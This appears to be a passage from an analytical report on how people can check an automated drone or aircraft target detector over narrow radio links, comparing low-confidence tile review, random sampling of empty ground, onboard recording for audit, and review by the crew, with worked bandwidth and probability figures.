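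Their drone first sends the small version, and a detector on the ground marks it. The drone then sends full-resolution tiles for the least confident detections, and a person checks each one, which the researchers assumed takes half a minute. They compared this with sending the entire 60-megapixel image at full resolution. The table shows their results for a 176 kbit/s link under different limits on transmission time.

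| Time limit for transmission | Response time compared with sending everything | Recall lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 7.1 times faster | 25.7 points |
| 10 minutes | 3.7 times faster | 11.2 points |
| 30 minutes | 1.5 times faster | 2.8 points |

The fastest option therefore missed about 26 more aircraft in every 100. These figures come from only five satellite test images of airports, where nobody was trying to hide the aircraft.

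The system also misses some of the detector's errors because it requests tiles only for the boxes with the lowest confidence. It never requests a tile for a place with no box, and it may not request one for a box with a confident but wrong label. People could choose tiles themselves, but they would need a reason to suspect a particular place, and the small picture may not give them one.

Requesting the full frame also takes time, and the target may leave before the frame arrives. A mobile launcher can leave within five minutes of firing, and at 64 kbit/s the full frame, compressed tenfold, takes 78 seconds to send, more than a quarter of that time. The request also has to reach the drone, and the drone must still have the frame. If jamming has cut the link, the reviewer has to wait or decide without the frame.

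### Random samples of unmarked ground

The drone could also send chips from places where the detector found nothing. These chips are a useful check on the detector only if they are chosen without regard to its scores. At 64 kbit/s, an 8-bit chip compressed tenfold takes 0.8 seconds to send, so sending one a minute would use little more than 1% of the link.

If a share *q* of the unmarked areas contains a vehicle that the detector missed, the chance that at least one of *n* random chips shows one is

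*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If a new paint scheme defeats the detector so often that 1% of unmarked areas contain a missed vehicle, 300 chips of unmarked areas have a 95% chance of showing at least one. Sending one chip a minute would take five hours and use about four minutes of transmission time in total. If the only hidden object is a launcher in one of 10,000 unmarked areas, the same 300 chips have a 3% chance of showing it.

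Taking more samples along roads and treelines would improve the odds of finding a single launcher, until an opponent learned the pattern. The reviewer also has to recognise the vehicle after looking at many chips of empty ground. Mixing the samples with chips from real detections, without saying which are which, might keep reviewers more alert, though nobody appears to have published a test of this.

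### Recordings for later audit

Storage is much easier to add to a drone than radio capacity. At 56:1 compression, an hour of high-definition video takes about 12 gigabytes, so a one-terabyte drive could hold more than 80 hours. Sending an hour of that video over the 64 kbit/s link would take 17 days, so in practice the audit has to wait until the drone lands.

Some systems store only the detections. Scaleout, a software company, describes a drone that writes its detections to a small onboard database and sends them when a radio link returns. This preserves reports that jamming would otherwise block. Reviewers can find what the detector missed only if the drone also keeps unannotated frames.

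*Method of UAV Inspection of Photovoltaic Modules* (2025) describes a civilian version that gives the reviewer more to check. The drone looks for faults in solar panels and sends a few kilobytes per alert, including links to media that a person can use to verify the fault. Solar panels don't move, so checking a day later may not matter. A military audit a day later comes too late to stop a mistaken strike, but it could reveal a new kind of patch before the next mission.

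When a drone crashes or is shot down, its operators lose the recording. These losses may be concentrated in the best-defended areas, where deception is most likely. If so, an audit of recordings from the drones that returned would make the detector look more reliable than it was. Encrypting the recording would make it harder for an opponent who captures a drone to learn what its camera saw.

### Review by the aircraft's own crew

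On a crewed aircraft, the crew can see the full-quality picture before a radio link degrades it. *Overwatch Imaging's ASO Software Integrates AI with Sensors* (Burgess, 2026) describes a system that could help them use it. A small computer between the sensor and the operator's workstation runs the detector and alerts the crew when it finds something. Greg Davis, Overwatch Imaging's founder, says the system works with sensors like those on the US Navy's MH-60 Seahawk helicopters and P-8 Poseidon patrol aircraft.

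Unlike a remote reviewer with an image chip, the crew can check an alert within seconds and turn the camera to look from another angle or examine the ground nearby. The crew may also know that the aircraft has just flown over a similar vehicle, or that smoke is obscuring the view.

However, the system's purpose is to let the crew stop watching the screen. Davis says the Navy collects more data than its people can look at, and that computers should look at the raw data while crews make decisions. If the detector misses a boat, the crew gets no alert and may be busy with something else. The software can also take control of the sensor and influence where the camera points, and the recording can't show a target the camera never faced.

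A crew member on a patrol aircraft who has examined the full picture could send their judgement in a 200-byte message, along with a chip and the small frame. At 64 kbit/s, with the chip compressed tenfold, this would take about a second and a half. A commander elsewhere may still have to rely on the crew's word. Most small drones have no crew on board, so this option isn't available where links are often weakest.
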